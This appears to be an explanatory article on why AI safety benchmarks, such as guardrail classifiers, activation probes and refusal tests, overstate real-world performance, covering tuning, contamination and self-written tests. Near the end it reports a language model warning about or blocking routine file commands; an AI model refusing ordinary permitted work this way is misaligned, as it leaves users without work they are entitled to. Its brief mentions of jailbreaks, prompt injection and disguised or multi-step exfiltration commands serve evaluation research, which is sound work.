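# External validity of safety benchmarks: why safety systems are tested on independent datasets

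## What safety benchmarks test and what external validity means

A safety benchmark is a fixed test for a component meant to keep an AI system from doing harm. Its external validity is the degree to which the result holds for people, data and settings outside the test. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a detector of malicious prompts that scored 0.997 on new prompts from the same sources as its training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of detector scored 0.912 on prompts from sources not used in its training.

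Developers publish such scores when they release a product. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in several provisions, including the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A regulator who sees a score of 0.997 wants to know how the product will behave in use, and cares about the test prompts only as evidence of that.

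### Safety systems and their benchmarks

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe, so that the application can block what it flags. Meta's PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard work this way. Both handle only text, and Fomin notes that neither can process descriptions of the tools an AI agent can call, so some benchmarks of attacks on agents cannot test them.

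An activation probe uses the computation of the model it protects instead of running a separate language model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Fomin took the last layer's activations at the last token of the user's message from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This method takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

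In safety training, by contrast, developers change the weights of the model itself until it refuses harmful requests, without adding a component. A benchmark then tests the model's own answers.

A benchmark for any safety system has four parts: items (usually prompts), a label for each item that records the right outcome, a grader that compares the system's outcome with the label, and a score that summarises the comparisons. For a classifier or a probe, the grader can be a few lines of code that check "flagged" against "harmful". Safety training is harder to grade because the model responds in free text. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, for example, are public benchmarks that test how a model responds to harmful requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) credits them with standardising important parts of refusal testing. A person, a search for phrases such as "I can't help", or a second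 language model has to decide whether each response is a refusal. Whichever is used acts as a classifier within the benchmark and makes errors of its own.

Safety training is usually scored by the refusal rate or the share of attacks that succeed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. These proportions give a mildly rude answer the same weight as a working weapon design.

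### Detection rate, false positives and AUROC

Detectors usually give each prompt a score, and the system flags every prompt that scores at or above a decision threshold the operator picks. In a simplified example, a benchmark has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the detector gives only three different scores.

| Detector's score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 |
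| 0.70 | 25 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 15 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

A detection rate means very little without the matching false-positive rate, because raising a detector's threshold lowers both. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 85 of 100 harmful prompts (a detection rate of 85%) and 10 of 100 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 10%). At 0.9, the same detector misses 25 more attacks and raises 8 fewer false alarms, so the rates fall to 60% and 2%. Fomin's probe shows the same tradeoff on real data. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut its false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7% and its detection rate for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training) from 71.2% to 59.5%.

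AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The table yields 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 8,130 of them, the two tie in 1,670, and the harmless prompt scores higher in 200, so the AUROC is (8,130 + 835) / 10,000, or about 0.90. Fomin's 0.997 and 0.912 are AUROC values, and the drop between them is larger than it looks, because the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 3 in a thousand to 88 in a thousand.

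AUROC can also hide a failure that matters in practice. Suppose every score in the table were halved on a new dataset. The ranking would not change, so AUROC would stay at 0.90, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. Fomin reports that the best threshold did vary widely depending on which dataset was left out of training.

AUROC needs both malicious and benign prompts. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's results, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. On an all-malicious dataset, accuracy is the same as the detection rate, so a detector that flags everything scores 100%. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), another study of probes for malicious prompts, avoids this problem by comparing each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of benign prompts. Each dataset's score then depends partly on benign prompts from other sources.

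### Internal, construct and external validity

The vocabulary for judging such scores comes from the methodology of experiments. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), by Campbell and Stanley, builds on an earlier article by Campbell and deals with research on teaching. Suppose a class gets a new textbook and its marks go up. Internal validity concerns whether the textbook caused the improvement in that class. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect would hold for. Campbell and Stanley listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity, and they warned that a design feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. They regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. They called the question of external validity "never completely answerable" because it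 shares the general problem of induction.

A safety score has internal validity if the safety system produced the result on this benchmark. Suppose a developer reports that a new round of safety training cut successful attacks from 40% to 5%. If the developer also replaced the grader between the two runs, the drop may come from the new grader, a threat that Campbell and Stanley called "instrumentation". *A Meta Review of Evaluation Failures Across Machine Learning*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, draws on 107 survey papers to sort these failures into internal and external ones. Its internal failures are those that arise within a single benchmark, such as an unfair comparison with a baseline.

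External validity concerns whether a result holds beyond the benchmark that produced it. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* describes the expectation that a method that does well on one dataset designed for a task should also do well on other datasets that match the task. New methods often fail to meet this expectation.

Construct validity has a separate origin, in psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To decide between these interpretations, the investigator has to collect evidence that would favor one over the other, such as how scores relate to social class or vocational aims. A refusal rate is ambiguous in the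 same way. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests may be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may be refusing nearly everything that mentions a chemical. To tell which, a benchmark must also include harmless requests about chemicals.

Cronbach and Meehl also defined content validity, which a test has when its items sample the universe the investigator cares about. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 study of whether AI agents could escape human control, grades existing evaluations on construct, content and external validity.

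Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, treated construct and external validity as two kinds of generalisation. Construct validity concerns representation, or what general categories the particular people, treatments and measures in a study stand for. External validity concerns extrapolation, or whether the effect holds when those people, treatments and measures vary. Extrapolation can also run between equally specific cases. In their example, a preschool programme helped poor African American children in Memphis with reading, and a reader wonders whether a similar one would help poor Hispanic children in Dallas with mathematics. Much of the extrapolation from safety scores is of this kind, such as from jailbreaks that hobbyists typed into a chat window to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a company's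 email.

Evidence for one kind of validity does not establish another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about trials of AI assistance: showing that a study measured the right thing does not show that the result generalises, and showing that AI access caused a difference shows neither. Calling a benchmark valid also makes little sense without naming the claim it is supposed to support. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), recent work shares the premise that validity is assessed for a particular claim and that stronger claims need more evidence. The claim "this detector separates these 10,000 prompts" needs only a correct count. "This detector recognises jailbreaks" also needs construct validity, and "this detector will protect our customers next year" needs external validity as well.

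### Four senses of independence

The obvious way to test external validity is to evaluate a system on data that are independent of its developers. Developers can compromise that independence in four ways: they can train on the dataset, tune on it (by using its results to set a threshold, pick a layer or decide which version to ship), write it, or choose it from all the datasets on which they might have reported a score. A dataset is fully independent only if the developers have done none of these things, and many test sets treated as independent don't meet that standard.

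| Test data | Not trained on | Not tuned on | Not written | Not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark that the developers used to set the threshold | yes | no | yes | no |
| Prompts that the developers wrote after training and tuning had ended | yes | yes | no | no |
| The developers' own untouched test set, which an outside auditor decides to use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Public dataset that an auditor picks, unaware that the developers trained on it | no | yes | yes | yes |
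| Unpublished prompts from an outside evaluator | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Fomin's study shows how datasets can be left out of training but still used for tuning. Its main method is leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. In the comparison of four language models, however, Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by its overall accuracy on those same left-out datasets. This kind of selection tends to inflate the left-out scores, so it gives no reason to doubt that a gap exists, though the true gap may be somewhat wider.

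It is not always clear whether a test set is independent of the training data. Developers do not train on the prompts in a held-out split, but those prompts come from the same source as the training data and share its formatting, authors and phrasing. Two datasets with different names can be almost as similar. Fomin merged a small dataset, Gandalf, into a larger one, Mosscap, because both revolve around the same password-guarding instructions. Had they stayed separate, holding out one would have left a very similar dataset in the training data. Large language models also learn from so much of the internet that they may already have seen test items that everyone believed were held out, as Yu and colleagues point out.

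### Independent and representative

Independence depends on how a dataset relates to the people who built the system, while representativeness depends on how it relates to the system's eventual use. A dataset can have either without the other. A random sample of last month's traffic from the developers' own product represents that product well, but it is not independent if they tuned the detector on it. An outsider's collection of elaborate role-play jailbreaks is independent, but it may not resemble anything the product's customers type.

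Statisticians get a representative sample by selecting at random from a known population. Shadish and colleagues observe that experimenters seldom manage this even for people, and still more rarely for treatments, outcomes and settings. Treatments are hard to sample at random because there is usually no definitive list of the possible ones, and nobody has a list of all harmful prompts either. Researchers therefore have to choose cases deliberately, either varied or typical ones. Shadish and colleagues consider both methods practical, but no statistical theory justifies a formal inference from cases chosen this way to the wider population. Fomin acknowledges that the score from leave-one-dataset-out testing may be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets do not represent production traffic.

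The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful prompts are. In Fomin's benchmark 47% of the prompts are malicious, a far higher share than most products are likely to receive. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the detector in the table, with its threshold at 0.5, would flag 85 of the 100 harmful prompts in a set of 100,000 and 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, even though the detection rate and the false-positive rate are the same as on the benchmark.

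How often users make each kind of harmful request also matters. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from the benchmark AIR 2024. For each kind of request, they multiplied the share that the model did not refuse by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, a difference of 13 percentage points. Self-harm requests make up 0.05% of the conversations and sexual ones 5.93%, so the expected number of unrefused requests per million queries is about 11 for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content, or roughly 800 times as many. (Yu and colleagues give a figure equal to 1,200 for sexual content, which does not match their inputs.) These estimates hold only for a product whose users ask for the same things as the people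 in WildChat.

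## How tuning to a benchmark raises its score

A safety system can do worse in use than its published score suggests for three separate reasons. Let R be the reported score, F the score the same system would get on fresh items from the benchmark's own source, I its score on an independent source, and D its performance in deployment. The whole difference is then

R − D = (R − F) + (F − I) + (I − D)

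R − F is the reuse gap, which arises when developers choose or adjust a system based on its results on the test items. F − I is the source gap, which arises when the system has learned patterns specific to the source of its data. I − D is the deployment gap, which comes from any remaining differences between the independent dataset and real traffic.

Suppose a detector has a reported accuracy of 97%, and would get 94% on new items from the original source, 85% on an independent dataset and 78% in the product. An auditor with the independent dataset can measure the 12-point drop from 97% to 85%, but can't tell how much of it is the reuse gap (3 points) and how much is the source gap (9 points), and can't measure the further 7-point drop in the product. To separate reuse from source, the auditor also needs new items from the original source. Any of the gaps can be negative, since an independent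 dataset may be easier than the original.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) makes the same separation for image classifiers, under the names "adaptivity gap" and "distribution gap". It also includes a term for chance in the new test set, which matters when that set is small. A detector with a true accuracy of 90% will often score 2 points higher or lower on 200 items by chance.

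Ulurmak and Kurban treat benchmark optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They also caution that a symptom such as a gap does not identify the mechanism behind it. There are several mechanisms, and they need different remedies.

### The best of many variants

A developer who tries 20 settings of a detector on one test set and reports the best score has selected partly for quality and partly for luck. Suppose the detector's true accuracy is exactly 90% at every setting, and the test has 200 items. The scores scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. A single setting scores 94% or more about 3% of the time. The best of the 20 scores reaches 94% almost half the time and averages 93.8%. The developer therefore reports a figure nearly 4 points too high on average, although each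 individual measurement was unbiased.

With 10,000 items, the same procedure inflates the score by about half a point. The calculation assumes the variants make independent errors. Real variants of one detector tend to fail on the same items, so their scores differ less by chance and the inflation is smaller.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the general bound. Take k systems that the developers fixed before anyone looked at the n test items. The probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). This combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent items strays from its expected value, with the union bound, which adds up the k separate chances of a large error. Setting the probability to δ and solving for ε gives

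ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 200 items and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is 12.9 points for 20 systems and 9.6 for one. These figures are much larger than the 4 points in the example because the bound has to hold for systems of any accuracy, for errors in both directions, and in 95% of cases instead of on average. Because ε depends on the logarithm of the number of systems, testing 2,000 systems raises it only to 16.8 points. The number of items matters more, since quadrupling it halves ε.

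### Scores that steer the next attempt

Developers rarely fix all their systems in advance. They test one, look at the score, change something and test again, so the bound no longer applies. A 200-item test can return 201 different scores, and each might lead the developers to build a different second system. After two scores, there are 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible third systems. A guarantee has to cover all of them, because the test data helped determine which one the developers built. Over 20 rounds, this replaces k = 20 with about 201¹⁹ and raises the bound from 12.9 points to 51.

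*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) expresses the same problem in terms of the amount of data needed. If an analyst fixes m questions in advance, the number of items needed to answer them all accurately grows with the logarithm of m. If the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers, and each answer is a plain average over the data, the number grows in proportion to m, even with a single round of adaptation.

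Blum and Hardt constructed an attack that raises a benchmark's public score without any knowledge of the task. The attacker submits k lists of random yes-or-no labels, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by chance. The attacker keeps those and, for each item, takes the majority label among them. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. In the simulation, the public score used 4,000 labels, and another 8,000 were held out. The final list did no better than chance on the held-out labels, but its public score was strongly biased upward. A rough calculation for 500 random lists gives a public score of about 58%. The error grows with √(k/n), where n is the number of labels used for the public score, so a hundred times as many submissions make the error ten times as large.

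*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists ordinary ways of tuning to a benchmark: using the test data to adjust a model's settings, select features, or decide when to stop training. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a case from a Higgs boson challenge on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. The team that led the public ranking, among nearly 2,000 participants, had by its own account adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It came eighth in the final ranking, which used a dataset held back from the public ranking.

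Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits the feedback. The organiser announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, there can be at most about a hundred new announcements however many systems the developers submit, which limits the number of possible sequences of announcements. The worst-case error for k submissions and n test items is then of the order of (ln(k)/n)^(1/3). For 20 submissions and 200 items this is about 0.25, so the guarantee is of little use for small tests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

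Blum and Hardt also suggest why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm in practice. Developers who use the test score only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the last one are unknowingly following a procedure similar to the Ladder.

### Why a random split keeps a source's quirks

None of these remedies reduces the source gap, because they are all meant to make the score accurate for the original source. Suppose a team collects 500 jailbreaks from a web forum and 500 harmless emails. The forum's software put a quotation mark at the start of every post. The team randomly assigns 800 items to training and 200 to testing, so the quotation marks end up in both parts. A detector that looks only for those marks scores 100% on the test, but it may catch no jailbreaks from other sources.

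The quotation mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with harm. Training does not penalize the detector for using it, because rules about quotation marks and harmful intent both fit the training data, and the quotation mark rule is easier to learn. A larger held-out split would not help, since it would only measure the 100% score more precisely.

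The problem is worst when a dataset contains only malicious or only benign prompts. As Fomin points out, any feature that identifies an all-malicious dataset then also predicts the label. A detector can learn that prompts formatted like one jailbreak collection are malicious and that prompts formatted like office email are benign. Fomin found such shortcuts among the features that the probes weighted most heavily.

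### A bound for a change of source

Hoeffding's inequality does not hold when the training and test data come from different sources, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes, so the usual guarantee lapses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a replacement. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users and then has to work for a new user. For a classifier h that moves from a source S to a target T, the bound is

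error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term d(S, T) is a divergence that measures how different the inputs from S and T are with respect to the family of classifiers under study. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in the family achieves.

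The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error.

1. On T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. Their disagreement on T is at most their disagreement on S plus ½ d, by the definition of the divergence.
3. Their disagreement on S is at most the error of h on S plus the error of h* on S.

Adding these up leaves the error of h on S, ½ d, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

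The bound rarely yields a usable number. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. (Strictly, this classifier has to come from a somewhat larger family than the detector does, built from disagreements between pairs of classifiers.) If the best such classifier mislabels a share e of the items from each source, the estimate of ½ d is 1 − 2e. Fomin's classifier correctly named the dataset that a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If a classifier could separate an old and a new source of prompts that well, ½ d would be about 0.93. For a detector with an error of 2% on the old source, the bound would then guarantee only that its error on the new one is at most 95% plus λ, while flipping a coin has an expected error of 50%.

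The full bound also includes a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. With a 4,000-input linear probe and 10,000 unlabelled prompts from each source, this correction alone exceeds 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not limit it in this case.

λ depends on errors on the target, so measuring it takes labelled target data, and anyone who has that data can test the detector on it directly. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in most practical cases. This is doubtful for safety data, because datasets sometimes define harmful content differently. Suppose one source labels requests for phishing emails as malicious, and another, from a company that trains staff to spot phishing, labels the same requests as benign. If these requests make up 20% of both sources, every classifier gets each of them wrong on one source or the other, so λ is at least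 0.2. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that bringing two sources closer together can fail when no classifier does well on both.

A large divergence does not prove that a detector will fail, though, because the formula gives only an upper limit. A detector that ignores the features on which two sources differ may perform equally well on both. The theory does rule out a guarantee based on source data alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two target problems can produce identical source data and still require different answers on some inputs, so no method that uses only source data can be right about both. It also describes a newer approach in which the learner also receives unlabelled target data and can return no classifier if the target looks too different.

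### Contamination and thresholds fitted to each dataset

Contamination exposes whole test items, whereas adaptive reuse leaks information about the test set gradually, through repeated scores. If test prompts or near copies of them are in the training data, the system can get those items right by memorising them. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's items have leaked, and a detector gets all of those right and 80% of the others. Its reported accuracy is 84%, but it would be 80% on fresh items.

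Contamination can also hide a source gap. If a public independent dataset ends up in a model's training data, the model's score on it also rises, and the drop that the auditor is looking for shrinks or disappears. Ulurmak and Kurban cite several surveys that warn that test results can overstate generalisation unless evaluators protect, update or redesign their test sets. Auditors can search for leaked items, but they need some access to the training data or to the model's behaviour on the test items.

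Tuning the threshold can raise a benchmark score without changing the model. For example, a detector might score harmful prompts at 0.9 and harmless ones at 0.6 on dataset A, but at 0.5 and 0.2 on dataset B.

| Threshold | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 100% |

An evaluator who picks the best threshold for each of two datasets reports 100% accuracy on both. A product must use one threshold, and if the datasets are equally large and evenly split between harmful and harmless prompts, no single threshold does better than 75% overall. The evaluator chose the thresholds using labels that nobody has in deployment.

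*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text that a language model will read) without retuning their thresholds for each test. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed for every other test. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. The missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them would have to be close to zero. The original threshold was also fragile, because the dataset had 399 benign prompts and a 1% false-positive rate therefore depends on the four that score highest.

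### The ImageNet and Kaggle replications

In the 2010s, many researchers expected the reuse of test sets to be the main problem. Thousands of models had competed on the same few test sets for years, which in theory could cause a great deal of overfitting. Two studies from 2019 checked whether it had.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images from about the same years and paid crowdworkers to judge, under nearly the same instructions, which images showed a given object. The new CIFAR-10 set held 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set held 10,000. Every model scored lower on the new set than on the original, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%.

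The ranking of the models barely changed. If reusing the old test set had caused the drop, later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have gained more on the old test set than on the new one. Recht and colleagues instead found that each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. This is evidence against a reuse gap that grows over time. They acknowledge that it does not rule out a roughly constant gap, because a penalty that affected all models equally would produce the same pattern.

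"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that its new test images were probably slightly harder than the original ones. The evidence came from three new versions of the ImageNet test set, all correctly labeled and drawn from the same pool of Flickr images. The versions differed only in the share of crowdworkers who had accepted each image.

| How the images were chosen | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy, in points |
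|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest shares | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A detail of data cleaning thus changed accuracy by 14 points. That is about the full range among the study's convolutional networks, excluding AlexNet, an early network, and the models tuned to match it. The matching was also imprecise because some shares were based on only ten workers, which may account for part of the 11.8 points. Either way, the experiment makes it hard to separate the reuse gap from the source gap, because Recht and colleagues tried to collect new items from the same source but got results like those expected from a different one.

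Kaggle competitions test the effect of reuse more cleanly, because the platform divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout and on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Among the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 percentage points and was negative about as often as positive, even though some competitions received up to 35,000 submissions. The top entries showed somewhat more overfitting, typically less than 1 point.

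Five of the 34 had larger gaps. In one, the division into public and private parts was not random. In three others, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study. They conclude that a change in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

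### Does the reassurance carry over to safety data?

That last conclusion seems to carry over. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation (repeated random splits of the training data) and did almost exactly as well on the official held-out splits. Its score fell only when the data came from a different source. The comparison is rough, since the held-out splits cover six of the datasets, but it shows no sign of a large reuse gap.

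The finding that reuse does little damage comes from large test sets, so it is less certain to hold for safety benchmarks, which can be small. Biswas's groups of attacks contain between 60 and 396 items, and the smallest official test split in Fomin's benchmark has 116 prompts. With 60 items, the bound is 17.5 points even for a single system fixed in advance. The items are also often related. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak template are closer to one independent item than to fifty, like many recordings from the same seven people.

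Kaggle's contestants also had a reason not to overfit to the public score, because the labels were hidden and they risked losing on the private score. The developer of a safety system can usually download a public benchmark with its labels, run it as often as they like and publish the result without facing a private test.

There is some evidence that rankings are less stable for safety systems. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce one data source, whereas safety datasets differ in the type of attack, the format and the definition of harm. Fomin compared probes that read the model's activations at different positions in the prompt. On HarmBench, a probe at the last token before the model's answer scored 65%, while one at the last token of the user's message scored 43%. On LLMail, another attack dataset, the first position scored 29% and the second 71%. A developer who chose the position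 using HarmBench would therefore have scored 42 points lower on LLMail than with the other position.

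## What happens when developers write or choose their own tests

Developers who write their own test items or choose which datasets to report control what the test contains, so they can get a misleadingly high score even if they keep every test item out of training and tuning.

### Why self-written tests miss the same failures as the system

Developers of a safety system build defences against the failures they have thought of, and they draw on the same ideas when they write a test. If they never thought of an attack, the system has no defence designed for it and the test doesn't include it, so it can't lower the score.

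A detector can score much higher on its developers' own test than it would across all attacks. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of attack. The developers think of 60, and their detector catches 95% of those attacks and 20% of the others. Their test covers only the 60 kinds, so the detector scores 95%, but its true detection rate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20, or 65%. An outsider who tested 60 kinds chosen at random would measure 65% on average. An outsider who had read the same papers as the developers might test 50 of the developers' kinds and 10 others, and would measure (50 × 95 + 10 × 20) / 60, or 82.5%.

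Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, calls this problem "self-refereeing". AgentTrust is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a command that deletes files, before the action runs. It allows the action, warns about it, blocks it or sends it for review. Most of its performance comes from 170 hand-written rules. Yang developed the rules using a 300-scenario benchmark from the same project, and also assigned the benchmark's labels. An early release with 22 rules scores 44.3% on this benchmark, and a later one with 86 rules scores 97.7%. Some of that rise is surely real improvement, but the benchmark can't measure how much comes from fitting the rules to these particular scenarios.

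One of Yang's experiments exposed a gap in the benchmark. AgentTrust has a component that decodes disguised commands, such as a delete command that an attacker has split into pieces. Switching it off left accuracy on the benchmark's 300 scenarios unchanged at 95.0%, because few of them contain disguised commands. On a second set of 630 scenarios, about 95 of which contain such commands, switching it off lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 90.3% and raised the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust failed to stop from 6.4% to 15.7%. A developer with only the first benchmark could have concluded that the component was useless and deleted it.

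### AgentTrust's three countermeasures

Yang lists three countermeasures: isolating certain rules, building a separate set of scenarios, and publishing the data.

Yang isolates four rules that recognise made-up web addresses in the benchmark, such as evil.com. Leaving them out of the product and the headline result lowers accuracy on the 300 scenarios from 97.0% to 95.0%. This removes the most blatant leak from the test into the system, but doesn't address any leakage through the other 170 rules.

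The 630 scenarios in the separate set cover programming languages and tools that the first benchmark leaves out. Yang wrote them after freezing a version of the rules, so a single run at that point would have been a reasonable test of that version. But when a scenario revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The published accuracy of 96.7% (95.4% in another run in the same paper) is therefore for a system that had already been patched for some of its failures on this test. Yang discloses this and does not claim that the scenarios were new to the system. Reporting the score from before the patches, or replacing every scenario that led to a new rule, would have avoided the problem.

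Even an unpatched score would have reflected gaps in the project's own tests. AgentTrust also looks for attacks made of several harmless-looking steps, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to a website. Switching this component off changed neither score, because both test sets present each action on its own. Yang acknowledges the gap and plans a benchmark of multi-step attacks.

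Publishing the scenarios, labels and code lets outsiders find such gaps and dispute the labels, but any errors remain until someone does. The labels matter most when Yang compares AgentTrust with other systems. Yang asked DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to judge the actions in the same 300 scenarios, and it scored 82.3% against AgentTrust's 95.0%. Yang found that the model tended to warn about or block routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server (a machine for trying out software before release). Yang counts these responses as errors, but also describes them as commendable caution from a model that lacked the context. An outsider might have labelled some of these commands differently, which would narrow the difference.

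### When developers should write the test

Developers have to write some tests themselves, because no public dataset could cover behaviour that depends on how their system is built. AgentTrust has 13 tests for guarantees about its own behaviour, and five of them check what it does when part of it breaks. For example, if it can't reach the language model it consults about ambiguous actions, it must send the action to review. The 630 scenarios are also useful as regression tests, which check that a new version still handles failures the developers have already fixed. They are weak only as evidence that AgentTrust will stop attacks nobody on the project has seen.

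Developers also know their own policy, so they can label disputed requests, such as those for phishing emails, the way their product requires, and they see what their users type and complain about. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. The participants in industry said they used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks. Interviews with five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't show how common this is. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research that found companies rarely share their internal tests or let outsiders examine them, so customers have to take the results on trust.

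Sometimes no suitable outside dataset exists because the risk is new or researchers have neglected the users' language. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English and one was only in Korean. The developers of a Korean chatbot would probably have had to write many of their own tests.

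Outside datasets have gaps too. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. An outside dataset is useful because its authors probably overlooked different things than the developers did. Using several datasets helps more, but less than their number suggests, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 reused older datasets for some or all of their items.

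### Choosing datasets as a form of tuning

Suppose a detector has detection rates of 98, 96, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 72, 65 and 50% on ten public datasets, for an average of 82.3%. If the developers report only the best four, the average rises to 95.3%, although all four results are correct. Unlike tuning a threshold to fit the test, picking datasets by their results raises the reported average without changing the detector.

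Larger datasets don't solve this. They reduce the role of luck in picking the best of many variants, but the differences between these ten datasets are real, and more items would only measure them more precisely. Choosing which datasets to report can also reverse which system looks better. A rival system that catches 88% of attacks on every dataset scores nearly 6 points higher on average across all ten, but about 7 points lower on the chosen four.

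Picking datasets without looking at the results removes the bias, but the average can still vary a lot by chance. If four of the ten datasets were repeatedly drawn at random, their average would have a mean of 82.3% and a standard deviation of about 6 points.

The best measurements of this effect come from outside AI safety. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), Dau, Bagnall and colleagues showed that choosing the datasets can make a deliberately bad method look good. Researchers use their archive of time series, or sequences of measurements such as heartbeats, to compare classification methods. The bad method discards the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard method. It beat the standard method alone on all 20 datasets that Dau and colleagues picked for the purpose. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, it cut the error rate by at least one percentage point on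 only 19, and on one dataset accuracy fell by 23 points.

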